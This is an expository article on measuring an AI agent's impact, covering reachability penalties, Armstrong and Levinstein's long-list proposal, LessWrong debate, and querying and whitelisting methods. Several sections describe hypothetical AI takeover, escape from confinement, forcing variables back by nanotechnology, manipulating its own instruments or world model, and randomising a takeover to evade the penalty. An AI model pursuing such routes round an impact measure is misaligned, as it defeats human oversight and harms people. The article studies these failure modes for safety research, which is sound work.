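# Measuring an AI agent's impact: human-specified or agent-learned variables

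## Why a measure of impact depends on the variables it is computed over

An impact measure is a number that represents how much an AI agent's behaviour changes the world. AI safety researchers developed the idea mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. If the reward describes only the task, the agent has no reason to leave the rest of the world as it was. Designers can give it one by subtracting the impact score from the reward. They can also leave the reward alone and have a person examine any plan whose score passes some limit.

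To score an agent's impact, a program has to compare states of the world in terms of some set of variables, such as the position of a box, the pixels of a camera image, or the internal quantities of a neural network. People can specify these variables in advance, or the score can use the representation that the agent has learned. Either way, the result depends heavily on the set, and the same behaviour can be rated harmless over one set of variables and drastic over another.

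### The vase and the omelette

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose reward depends only on moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can penalise breaking it, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can foresee every disruption and set a penalty for it. The paper suggests penalising "change to the environment" in general, or giving the agent a limited budget for such change. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) had already proposed a penalty of this kind, one version of which is computed over billions of variables that people choose in advance.

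Some irreversible changes are part of the job. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set the vase beside an omelette. An agent that has to get quickly from one point to another can walk round a vase at the cost of a little time, whereas an agent that has to make an omelette cannot avoid breaking eggs. A hard constraint against irreversible change would save the vase and would also forbid the omelette, however much reward the omelette carried. A penalty is more flexible, because the agent can pay it when the task is worth the price. At each time step $t$ the agent receives

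$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that results. The state $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, the state with which the designer compares the result. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between the two into a number, and the scaling factor $\beta$ sets how much that number costs. With a suitable $\beta$ the penalty outweighs the seconds that the agent saves by walking into the vase, and does not outweigh the reward for the omelette. Nothing in the formula marks the eggs as intended and the vase as unintended. The price alone has to separate them.

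### Choosing a baseline and a deviation measure

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, which works when the agent is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant where other things change too. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent penalized for every irreversible departure from the starting state has an incentive to take the dish off the belt. In their experiments, agents with this baseline did so.

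An inaction baseline instead uses the state that would have come about if the agent had never acted. The person then eats the sushi either way, so the agent is not penalized for it. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own useful work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so the agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back to match the baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. They avoid it with a *stepwise* inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. Because some effects arrive late (a vase that the agent sets on the belt breaks only afterwards), they also compare how the two states would develop if the agent did nothing from then on. Even this baseline can mislead. Naiff and Goel (2023), in their review of the field,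 *Low-impact agency*, repeat the example of a self-driving car in a bend, where "doing nothing" means a crash.

Deviation measures fail in other ways. One natural choice scores how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, and it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as return is impossible. Breaking one vase then costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues replace it with relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state:

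$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $R(x; y)$ is how reachable state $y$ is from state $x$, and $S$ is the set of all states. A related measure, attainable utility, is based instead on how much reward the agent could still obtain under each of a set of reward functions.

Relative reachability averages the loss of reachability over all states, so the score depends on what counts as one state. In a world with two states, vase intact and vase broken, where nobody can mend a vase and reachability is either 1 or 0, breaking the vase makes one of the two states unreachable and scores 1/2. Adding a door that the agent can open and shut gives four states, two of which become unreachable when the vase breaks, so the score is still 1/2. If there is no door but the states distinguish three patterns of shards, there are again four states.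 The agent can reach all four while the vase is intact, but it can't turn one pattern into another, so after breaking the vase it can reach only one. The same breakage now scores 3/4, and with 99 patterns it would score 99/100.

### From microstates to features

Several levels of description lie between the physical world and the number in a penalty. The lowest is the microstate, a complete physical configuration of the world down to the quarks. No agent ever has access to one. An agent has observations, such as camera images, and a vast number of microstates would produce the same image. A coarse-graining then treats many observations as one because they agree on something, and each class that results is a macrostate: for instance, all the images that show an unbroken vase beside a shut door. A featurisation, finally, splits macrostates into separate factors, so that "vase intact" and "door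 shut" become two variables. The chain runs

microstates → observations → macrostates → features

and each level is a function of the one before it. A distinction that disappears at one step cannot come back at a later one. If the camera does not cover the floor under the table, no feature computed from its images can register what breaks there.

People can fix variables at any step. Engineers usually settle the observations when they choose a robot's sensors, but the coarse-graining and the features can be either specified by people or learned by the agent. A designer can write a rule, or train a classifier on labelled photographs, that maps an image to "vase intact". Alternatively, a network can learn to compress images into whatever internal variables help it predict the next image or earn reward, and designers can compute the impact score over those. People can also combine the two approaches.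 They might name the features and leave the agent to estimate their values, or let a network learn the variables and then select some by hand.

A measure of impact depends on how finely it describes the world. If the description puts every observation into one macrostate, nothing ever changes and impact is always 0. If it keeps every microstate separate, every change counts as impact. Armstrong and Levinstein treat this as the fundamental difficulty for the whole approach, because anything an AI does or doesn't do has physical effects, and merely switching it on leaves the world's particles arranged differently. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan. Whether it counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one can depend on how the state is represented and how distance is measured. A state that records the blade angles changes at every instant, while one that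 records only "fan on" stays the same.

In principle, the right description would distinguish any two microstates that differ in something people care about, and otherwise be as coarse as possible. If people care whether there is a vase in the room but not about its colour, green and blue vases belong in the same macrostate. This definition seems sound, but applying it is close to circular. Designers turn to impact penalties because they cannot write the complete reward function, and anyone who could list exactly the differences that matter would already have a good part of that function. An impact measure still requires less knowledge than the full function, because designers need to know only what matters, not how much it matters or in which direction.

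Naiff and Goel relay an argument against using ordinary large objects as the variables, with no appeal to human concerns. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that within a billion years the planets' orbits will have shifted noticeably. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison. People and planets are both large objects, so a measure computed over large objects gives people no priority.

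### Two routes past a vase

A small example shows how irrelevant variables affect a measure of impact. A robot has to cross a room and can walk round a vase or through it. The baseline is the robot standing still, with the vase intact and the door shut, and the measure counts how many variables differ from their baseline values. The first version of the example has two variables, "vase intact" and "door shut". The second version divides the air in the room into 1,000 cells and adds a variable for each, and the robot disturbs 600 cells on either route.

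| Variables counted | Robot walks round | Robot walks through |
|---|---|---|
| Door only | 0 | 0 |
| Vase and door | 0 | 1 |
| Vase, door and 1,000 air cells | 600 | 601 |

The gap between the routes is 1 in both of the lower rows, but the air still affects the robot's choice because the robot can also stay where it is. Suppose crossing the room is worth 10, the detour loses 0.5 for the extra time, and standing still is worth 0. When impact is measured over the vase and door, walking round yields 9.5 and walking through yields $10 - \beta$, so any $\beta$ above 0.5 makes the robot go round. With the air cells included, walking round yields $9.5 - 600\beta$ and walking through yields $10 - 601\beta$. The detour still beats walking through only if $\beta$ is above 0.5, but it beats standing still only if $\beta$ is below about 0.016. No value satisfies both, so the robot either stays still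 or walks through the vase, depending on $\beta$.

Using the largest change in any single variable as the deviation measure does no better. Over vase and door, the detour scores 0 and the direct route scores 1, but both score 1 once the air is included. This is saturation, where every way of doing the task scores the maximum, so the penalty no longer affects which one the robot chooses. The detour also probably stirs more air because it is longer, contrary to the earlier assumption of equal disturbance. If it disturbs 620 cells and the direct route disturbs 580, the number of changed variables is 620 for the detour and 581 for the direct route, including the vase, so the route that breaks the vase gets the lower penalty.

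A designer can repair the example. If they give the vase a weight of 100 and set $\beta$ to 0.01, walking round scores 3.5 and walking through scores 3, so the robot takes the detour. Deleting the air cells also works. In both repairs, a person decides that the vase matters and the air does not. Changing the baseline only partly solves the problem. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the agent with a known safe policy instead of with inaction. If that policy is the detour, disturbed air stops counting as impact only where the two routes disturb the same cells in the same way.

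A learned representation might omit the air because the air is irrelevant to the robot's task, and it might omit the vase for the same reason.

### Counting only what the agent caused

Counting only the effects an agent *caused* doesn't remove the dependence on variables, because judgments about which event caused an outcome depend on them too. Suppose two agents each send a command to delete the same file, and the first command to arrive deletes it. This is like a well-known puzzle in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, analyse the puzzle with variables linked by equations, and ask whether the outcome would change if the candidate cause changed while certain other variables stayed fixed. If the only variables are the two commands and the deletion, the equation is that the file is deleted if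 either agent sends a command. The agents' roles are then identical, so both count as causes. If we add a variable for whether each command executed, with the second executing only if the first has not, only the first agent counts as a cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest argument for this. The second command did not execute, and if we hold that fixed and remove the first command, the file survives. No similar change makes the outcome depend on the second command. Halpern and Pearl accept that a causal claim holds only relative to a model and call this "a feature of our model, not a bug".

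The same extra variables change an impact score. Over the single variable "file deleted", with an inaction baseline, each agent scores 0 even though the file is gone, because the other would have deleted it anyway. When the two variables for execution are added, the first agent scores 2, because without it the second agent's command would have executed instead of its own. The second agent still scores 0.

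The coarse model is more contested than the refined one. Under Halpern's modified definition, the two commands in the three-variable model form a joint cause, and neither is a cause by itself. In the refined model, all three versions of the definition pick out the first agent alone. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives the same verdict for Suzy, with the qualification that it holds "in an appropriate causal model". However, adding detail does not always settle the verdict. Halpern's *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) proves that new variables can switch a verdict between "cause" and "not a cause" infinitely often, even when they preserve every relation in the original model. If the analysis also ranks situations by how normal they are and ignores the abnormal ones, the verdict can change at most once, from "cause" to "not a cause", but someone has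 to supply that ranking too. Halpern regards the choice of model as partly subjective and adds that it may depend on which variables the modeller is aware of. For example, an investigator who has never heard of the second agent will not include its command.

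## Fixing billions of coarse variables in advance

A designer can make the penalty work in the vase example by deciding that the vase matters and the air does not. Nobody could make that decision for every object on Earth, and Armstrong and Levinstein propose a way to avoid most such decisions. In their "twenty billion questions" approach, people list a vast number of coarse facts about the world, without worrying much about whether each one is important, and penalise an AI for changing how the whole set is likely to turn out. The proposal is aimed at an AI that could take over the world in pursuit of a harmless-sounding goal such as making paperclips. The designers need not foresee how it would do so, because nearly any plan on that scale should change something on the list. Armstrong had sketched the idea three years earlier in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), a post on the forum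 LessWrong, and the sharpest objections to it appeared in the comments there.

### The event that switches the AI on

As with the vase, the AI maximises its task reward minus a scaled impact penalty, $U = u - \beta R$. Armstrong and Levinstein want $u$ to have an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much effort, so that even enormous success can't outweigh an enormous impact. In the 2012 version, the AI gets reward for each paperclip up to a thousand and none after that.

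The baseline is a world in which the AI never starts. To make that world possible, the designers send the activating signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. $X$ is the event that the signal arrives and the AI starts, and $\neg X$ is the event that the gas blocks the signal. The designers want to use the AI, so they make $X$ almost certain, but the AI can still work out what the world would probably look like given $\neg X$.

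People might behave differently because they could see the AI running, so Armstrong and Levinstein put it in a sealed box to hide whether it is on. Any visible difference between the two cases then has to come from the AI's decisions. A blocked signal would also puzzle the designers, who would probably try again. For that problem, the paper refers to separate work on making an AI ignore such attempts.

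### Cells, and the variables to leave out

Comparing the two cases world by world doesn't work. Switching the AI on already changes the microstate, so every complete description of a world has probability 0 either given $X$ or given $\neg X$.

So Armstrong and Levinstein coarse-grain. Their examples of variables are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Armstrong's 2012 list also has the sewage pumped through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. To constrain a superintelligent AI, they think, people would need millions if not billions of such variables. For any world $w$, the vector $V_w$ holds the values that all the variables take in $w$, with quantities such as pressure rounded into ranges. Two worlds with the same vector belong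 to the same cell, even if one contains the AI and the other does not. The penalty is

$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

For each cell, the AI estimates the probability that the world ends up there if the AI is on and the probability if it is off. $R$ is the largest gap between these two estimates across all cells. Suppose the list had only two entries, whether the pressure in Dhaka is above average and whether the Shanghai index closes higher. That gives four cells, and say each has probability 0.25 when the AI is off. If switching the AI on raises one cell to 0.40 and lowers the other three to 0.20 each, then $R$ is 0.15.

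Some variables have to stay off the list because they depend too directly on $X$. The AI's own electricity consumption, for example, differs between the two cases whatever the AI does, so it would add a penalty that no behaviour could avoid. The whole county's consumption can stay on the list if the AI's share is too small to notice among normal fluctuations. In the 2012 thread, Armstrong adds that small disturbances should leave the variables unpredictable, large ones should shift them in a way that the AI can predict, and at least one variable should be likely to reveal misbehaviour. He calls this "a tall order" but thinks a list could satisfy it well enough to make an AI safer. The designers therefore still make judgements about the list, but these are mostly about cause and effect and much less about what is valuable.

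### Why the entries can be rough

The variables only define the cells, so nobody has to measure them. The AI estimates the probabilities as best it can from whatever it knows. Its ignorance even helps a little, because if it can't tell how some minor act would affect the Shanghai index, its two estimates for the index will be close together and the act will incur almost no penalty. A deliberate plan to move the index, however, will change the AI's own forecast.

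The variables don't need exact meanings either. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest defining the stock exchange's closing numbers as the output of one particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, that wire might carry a blank signal or noise. The definition would then have nothing to do with share prices, but it would still sort worlds into cells, and worlds with the same noise would share a cell whether or not the AI was on. They contrast this with giving an AI a goal, where the terms must mean what people intend, because an AI that pursues a badly defined "happiness" will bring about whatever fits the definition. A badly defined variable is only one loose constraint among billions.

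In the 2012 thread, a critic objected that anyone who could make an AI care about the iron in the atmosphere, rather than a sensor reading or its own belief about the iron, had already solved much of the problem of making it care about human preferences. Armstrong disagreed. He thought he could define iron from standard physics in a few weeks, that "Earth's atmosphere" would also require a definition of position, and that "love" would be far harder to define. He also thought an imperfect definition of iron would be enough if it tracked something in the atmosphere that a misbehaving AI might disturb.

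Naiff and Goel add that the listed variables need not matter in themselves, because they can serve as proxies for things that do. Few people care about the Moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would affect many things they do care about. Allowing proxies makes the list much easier to write.

### Why a longer list should be harder to evade

An AI could probably find a harmful plan that leaves ten variables alone. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that this gets much harder as the list grows, because a plan has to satisfy every constraint at once. The number of possible combinations of values grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 266 yes/no variables give about $10^{80}$ combinations, roughly the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. They picture the constraints as the walls of a box in a space with billions of dimensions. The AI has to stay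 inside the box, near the point that represents the world in which it never started, and they hope that the whole box lies within the region that is safe for people.

A commenter in the 2012 thread raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of an indicator to stop working once someone optimises against it. Armstrong replied that the law applies mainly because indicators are short compared with what they stand for, so gaming the indicator is easier than improving the real thing. In his version of the proposal, a "master" AI writes the source code of a "disciple" AI that acts in the world, and people could list more measurements than there are bits in that code. He added that this guaranteed nothing. Comparing bits is a weak defence if the measurements are related, because a program of a few lines can hold a million thermostats at 20 degrees.

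In the same thread, Armstrong said he could find a loophole in any wish for immortality but would not know where to begin with a few million constraints on every kind of natural and artificial process. Another commenter replied that not knowing where to look for a flaw doesn't count in a design's favour. He imagined a group of people writing the constraints and a much cleverer person looking for a way round them. He guessed that each attempt might have a 1% chance of success. At a few days per attempt, that would mean a loophole within a year if nobody updated the list. Armstrong said he didn't know what to expect, and that the loophole-seeker would do much better if partial success were possible. Both were guessing, and Armstrong and Levinstein's paper contains no experiment that would help settle the question.

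The list has one clear advantage over measures based on what the agent itself can still do, such as attainable utility. An agent can sometimes evade those measures by building a second agent, whose abilities they don't cover. Naiff and Goel point out that this doesn't work against the list, because its variables describe the world. If the second agent drains a reservoir, the water level falls just as far as if the first had done it.

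### A test with 100 variables

Armstrong and Levinstein give no worked example of their formula, so this one is not theirs. In this example, there are 100 independent yes/no variables, each with a 0.5 probability of "yes" when the AI is off. Turning the AI on raises each probability to 0.9.

There are $2^{100}$ cells, about $10^{30}$, and without the AI each has the same tiny probability. With the AI, the most likely cell is the one where all 100 variables are "yes", and its probability is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.000027. No other cell's probability changes by as much, so $R$ is about 0.00003 out of a maximum of 1. Yet the two distributions barely overlap. Someone who guessed that the AI was on whenever 74 or more of the 100 results were "yes" would be wrong about once in a million times, whether the AI was on or off.

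The change shows up in two other deviation measures. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences over all the cells. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of cells, and here it is about 0.999998. Designers can also compare the variables one by one, without using cells, which gives a difference of 0.4 for each. The table compares the measures on this and some other changes to the same 100 variables.

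| What the AI does to the 100 variables | Largest difference in one cell | Total variation distance | Largest difference in one variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves one of them to 0.9 | about $6 \times 10^{-31}$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Moves all of them to 0.9 | about 0.00003 | nearly 1 | 0.4 |
| Makes all of them certainly "yes" | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 0.5 |
| Makes them all agree, with "yes" and "no" equally likely | 0.5 | nearly 1 | 0 |

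The published formula works when the AI makes one outcome likely, as in the last two rows, but fails when the AI changes a lot and leaves the details uncertain. The score can never exceed the highest probability that any cell has, with or without the AI, and that probability is tiny when nobody can predict billions of variables jointly. Adding variables therefore weakens the penalty. If the AI moves every variable from 0.5 to 0.9, the formula gives about 0.35 for 10 variables and about $2 \times 10^{-46}$ for 1,000. For twenty billion, the score has more than 900 million zeros after the decimal point. An AI could also exploit the formula by tossing twenty coins to choose among a million versions of a takeover that end in different cells. No cell would then have a probability above about one in a million.

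This is the reverse of what Armstrong wanted. In the 2012 thread he insisted that worlds differing in one attribute should count as at least as different as worlds differing in all of them. He compared the alternative to a guard who reports that no camera has seen an intruder, except for camera 5, which is broken for some reason. The first row of the table is an example of the camera 5 problem, and the formula scores it near zero.

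Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula as one norm that "could work" and say that softer versions might work too, so the calculation counts only against this norm, not against the long list. But the obvious replacements also have faults. On a long list, total variation distance can come close to its maximum of 1 even when each variable changes very little. If an AI nudged each of twenty billion independent variables from 0.5 to 0.50002, the distance would already be about 0.995, so a slight general disturbance would score almost as much as a catastrophe. Naiff and Goel restate the proposal as the expected size of the largest difference in any single variable between the actual state and the baseline state. With 100 random variables and independent draws of the two states, at least one variable will almost always differ, so this measure gives practically 1 both for an AI that moves everything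 to 0.9 and for an AI that does nothing.

Computing each variable's probability in both cases and then taking the largest difference avoids both problems. If one variable's probability changes by 0.4 and the rest stay the same, the score is 0.4 however many variables there are, as the camera example requires. But this measure misses changes in whether variables move together, as the last row of the table shows. If 100 banks each have an even chance of failing in some crisis, and an AI links them so that they all fail or all survive, no single bank's chance of failing has changed. The designers could add "all the banks fail" to the list as a variable, but only if they thought of it.

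### Holding the variables steady by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised an objection in the 2012 thread that a better norm does not answer. An AI can lower its penalty by controlling the world more, as well as by disturbing it less. He predicted that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the listed variables back to the values they would have had without the AI. Giving some variables more weight than others would not help. In his view, giving an AI a huge penalty to minimise over the state of the world was "an obvious recipe for building something that will exert lots and lots of power".

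His example was an AI that only answers questions. It says that a certain computer program will eventually stop. The answer makes the questioner sneeze, and because weather is chaotic, the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, escapes its confinement and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that no AI could foresee such an effect, and that the penalty depends only on what the AI expects.

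A commenter named wedrifid then changed the example so that the AI could plausibly foresee the consequences. The answer about the program amounts to a proof of a theorem, which leads to a new understanding of some detail of physics, and then to a new technology for producing energy. The AI foresees each step, and also that the researchers would learn from a refusal how important the question was. Since both answering and refusing will change the world, it takes drastic action to prevent the change. Yudkowsky endorsed this version. He had thought of a similar one in which the answer causes a researcher to break up with a partner, and the AI goes to extreme lengths to reunite them.

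Yudkowsky states the objection more fully in *Low impact*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. His examples include an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the annual number of deaths constant, and one that alters its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had stayed idle. Another AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies in its expected state. The annual number of deaths is the kind of statistic that people would put on a list of billions of variables. Including it gives an AI that cures cancer a reason to kill people, and a longer list includes more of the benefits people wanted from the AI.

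### Catching the AI before it has control

Armstrong and Levinstein accept part of this. They write that an extremely powerful AI could gain control of the world and then set the variables to any values it liked, so the list is meant to "catch the AI before it initiates sweeping changes". An AI that does not yet control the world has to build factories, acquire computers or get round people who resist, and each of these steps should change some variable on the list. In the 2012 thread, Armstrong says the penalty should be the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI that seized the world and restored the variables afterwards would still be penalized for the seizure. The formula in the paper has no term for time, but designers could get the same effect by listing each day's air pressure as a separate variable.

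His other reply is that the AI can always do nothing. Its task is easy and its reward is capped, so controlling the world would add very little to $u$, and even a small penalty should outweigh that gain. Christiano made this more exact by noting that if $u$ lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has no penalty, the AI will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The designers therefore need a penalty that is reliably at least 1 for a takeover by nanotechnology but still leaves some useful action worth taking. Another commenter addressed the worry that outputting nothing could itself reveal information. In the baseline, a chance event erases the AI's output, so if the AI chooses to output nothing, people see exactly what they would have seen after the erasure and react in the same way.

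How well these replies work depends on whether the takeover itself scores highly. Suppose, for illustration, that doing nothing gives $u = 0$ and $R = 0$, while doing the task openly gives $u = 1$ and $R = 0.3$, because people notice and react. Doing the task and also seizing control, to push the listed variables back towards the baseline, gives $u = 1$ and an $R$ that depends on the list. If the listed variables reflect the seizure and $R$ is 0.9, the AI does the task openly for any $\beta$ below about 3.3 and does nothing above that, as Armstrong wants. If they miss the seizure and $R$ is 0.1, seizing control beats doing the task openly at every positive $\beta$, and beats doing nothing whenever $\beta$ is below 10.

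In that second case, the obvious way to calibrate the penalty is dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very high $\beta$, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that a designer might take a million steps through the range where nothing happens and then jump past the safe range. With the invented numbers there is no safe range, because the AI takes over as soon as $\beta$ falls below 10. They also concede that there may be no safe value of $\beta$ even without a takeover, because people may report and discuss the fact that the AI did something. That could affect economic policy or the later development of AI, in which case every useful action would have a large impact.

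Christiano described a case in which he thought a suitable penalty was fairly easy to define. The list of variables covers only the world outside a well-insulated box, and only for the next hour. Halfway through the hour, the designers destroy everything in the box except a small register that holds the answer, which they read when the hour ends. Yudkowsky replied that the safety came from the time limit, the short output and the destruction of the computer, not from measuring impact. Christiano agreed that the scheme only formalised the instruction to stay in the box. He doubted that Armstrong's more ambitious aim, an AI that does useful work in the outside world with low impact, was possible.

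Armstrong and Levinstein's method for getting useful work out of a low-impact AI also offers an answer to the cancer example. They exempt a chosen effect by including it on both sides of the comparison. Suppose people want stock market advice, and let $A$ be the event that they announce the advice was good, which they will do if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year. The penalty then compares the probabilities given $X$ and $A$ with the probabilities given $\neg X$ and $A$. Without the AI, the advice comes from a chatbot or a random choice, and the fortune grows by luck. The world in which the AI made these people rich only has to resemble a world in which they got rich anyway, so making them poor again would not reduce the penalty. In medicine, the comparison would be with a world in which someone else found the cure, and the fall in deaths would appear on both sides. The method needs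 $A$ to have a reasonable chance of happening without the AI. Picking the best of a thousand stocks at random meets that condition, with a chance of one in a thousand, but stumbling on a cure for cancer probably does not. Arbital's entry warns against a looser exemption that covers everything that follows from completing the task. If the task is to paint all cars pink, that exemption would also excuse paint made of machines that go on replicating.

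The list is easiest to evade through its rough definitions. If the closing numbers of the Shanghai exchange are defined as whatever one wire carries, an AI can hold that variable steady by controlling the wire, without controlling the exchange. Armstrong saw a version of this problem in 2012. He thought that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos with little change in GDP, and that it could more plausibly keep steady whatever instruments reported GDP to it. His remedies were more variables, more varied ways of estimating each one, and an AI whose beliefs are about the world and not about its instruments. The last remedy again requires exact definitions, which the wire was supposed to make unnecessary. Naiff and Goel add that an AI might not need to control the wire, because it computes its impact from its own model of the world and so has an incentive to change the model until the impact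 looks small.

Arbital's entry calls Armstrong's suggestions "mostly shot down", though still an advance on having no suggestions. It also proposes using this kind of measure more modestly, to sort a plan's effects by size and show the large ones to human operators before the AI acts. With no penalty in its objective, the AI would have no direct reason to hold the death rate constant. But if the operators reject plans with large effects, and the AI does better when they approve, it again gains by finding plans that leave the listed variables unchanged.

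## Short lists of features and before-and-after comparisons

Armstrong and Levinstein need billions of variables because their AI might act anywhere on Earth. A robot that works in one office can damage only a limited number of things, such as the doors, the carpet and the boxes on the floor, and its owner could list most of them in a few minutes. Such a short list can include only things the owner cares about, and the robot can treat each entry as a firm rule. Designers of language-model agents use similar lists for software, where a program can compare the stored data before and after a task.

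### Asking before changing a feature

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, imagine a robot that has to cross an office and turn off a switch. They model the office as a factored decision problem, in which each state consists of separate features, such as the robot's position, whether each door is open and whether the carpet is clean. The robot sorts the features into three groups. It may change the free ones, such as its own position, and it must never change the locked ones. The rest are unknown, because the user never mentioned them, and the robot treats them as locked until the user tells it otherwise. Its plan is the solution to

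$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{with } x(s,a) = 0 \text{ wherever a locked or unknown feature has changed}$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the plan takes that action in that state, with later times counting for less. A further constraint ensures that $x$ describes a plan the robot could carry out. The baseline is the starting state, so a feature has changed if it differs from its starting value. Because the limit on changes is a constraint and not a penalty, the robot may not break a vase however large the reward, but the user can still allow it to make an omelette by marking the eggs as free to change.

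The quickest route to the switch crosses the carpet and dirties it. On two other routes, the robot has to open an inner door and move a box, which is a different box on each route. A fourth route goes around the boxes and only requires opening the inner door. The office also has a third box and another closed door, but the robot has no reason to ask about them because the best plan never touches them, whatever the user allows. To find which features to ask about, the robot first plans as if it could change everything. It then locks features that the plan changed and plans again, repeating this until no new features turn up.

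Suppose the robot may ask the user only one question, about two features. Zhang and colleagues give no times for the routes, so these are invented: 5 minutes over the carpet, 7 with the first box, 8 with the second, 10 round the boxes, and 20 for a long detour that changes nothing. The robot judges each possible question by its worst-case regret, which is the most extra time the robot could take compared with having asked the best question of the same length.

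| Robot asks about | Worst case: the user would allow | Time taken | Time after the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and inner door | Inner door and first box | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Carpet and first box | Inner door and first box | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| Inner door and first box | Carpet only | 20 | 5 | 15 |

The other three pairs have a regret of 13 or 15, so the robot asks about the carpet and the inner door. Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on 1,500 random 6-by-6 grids with ten carpets each. It always found as good a question as exhaustive search did, in less time. A simpler greedy rule often matched it when the robot could ask about only a few features, but did worse as that number grew.

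The 2018 method assumes that the robot already knows one safe route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops that assumption and lets the robot ask about one feature at a time until it finds a safe route or proves that there is none. In one example, both routes change feature 1, which the user will allow with probability 0.5. One route also changes feature 2 and the other also changes feature 3, and the user will allow each of these changes with probability 0.6. Starting with the feature most likely to be allowed takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with feature 1 takes 1.7, because a refusal there rules out both routes.

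These methods deal well with a feature that the user forgot to classify, since the robot leaves it alone or asks about it, but they can't deal with a feature that is missing from the model. Zhang and colleagues mention a cat that escapes when the robot leaves a door open. If the model has no variable for the cat, the robot can ask about the door but can't tell the user why the answer matters. The 2020 paper assumes that someone has given the robot its features and that the user understands them. It also assumes that only the robot changes them, which isn't true in the sushi restaurant.

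### Listing the changes an agent may make

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed listing permitted changes instead of changeable features. In his method, called whitelisting, the agent assigns each object it sees a probability of belonging to each of several classes. Designers list the class changes they accept, such as "egg to omelette", and the agent is penalized for any probability that moves between classes in a way not on the list. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that an object is a vase and 10% sure that it is a heap of shards. If the agent walks into the object and the two probabilities swap, 0.8 of the probability has moved from "vase" to "shards", and the penalty is proportional to 0.8. Turning an egg into an omelette carries no penalty because that change is on the list.

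Each entry in the list also applies in only one direction. Permission to turn shards into a vase doesn't include permission to turn a vase into shards, so the agent can repair things without a penalty but not break them. Because the agent is penalized for every change the designers left out, a gap in the list usually makes it too cautious.

Whitelisting does not penalise changes within a class. If the agent wipes a hard disk, the classifier still labels it a hard disk, so there is no penalty, however valuable the files were. A finer set of classes could include "blank disk", if someone thought of it. Whitelisting can also make an agent interfere with other people. If it is penalised for every unlisted change it observes, whoever made it, it gains by stopping people from breaking their own vases, much as the sushi agent gained by taking the dish off the belt. An inaction baseline removes part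 of this incentive, but the agent can still gain by preventing people's reactions to its own actions, because those reactions would not have happened if it had done nothing.

### Reading effects off a causal diagram

A person can also look for side effects before the agent acts, by drawing a diagram with arrows that show what influences what. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses diagrams with a node for the agent's decision, a node for its utility and nodes for any other variables the person includes. In one example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and wants the students to do well in a test. Attendance depends on the decision, on illness and on the number of graduate students in the class. A chain of arrows leads from the decision to attendance and then to the test results, but none leads from the decision to illness, so the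 lecturer can't influence illness.

Carey and colleagues define a *control incentive* on a variable $X$ by asking what would happen if $X$ alone took the value that a different decision would have given it. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, there is some situation and some alternative decision for which this would change the expected utility. They prove that a diagram with one decision $D$ and utility $U$ allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path

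$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

The lecturer can therefore have a control incentive on attendance but not on illness. The path shows only that the incentive is possible, and whether it exists depends on the actual quantities.

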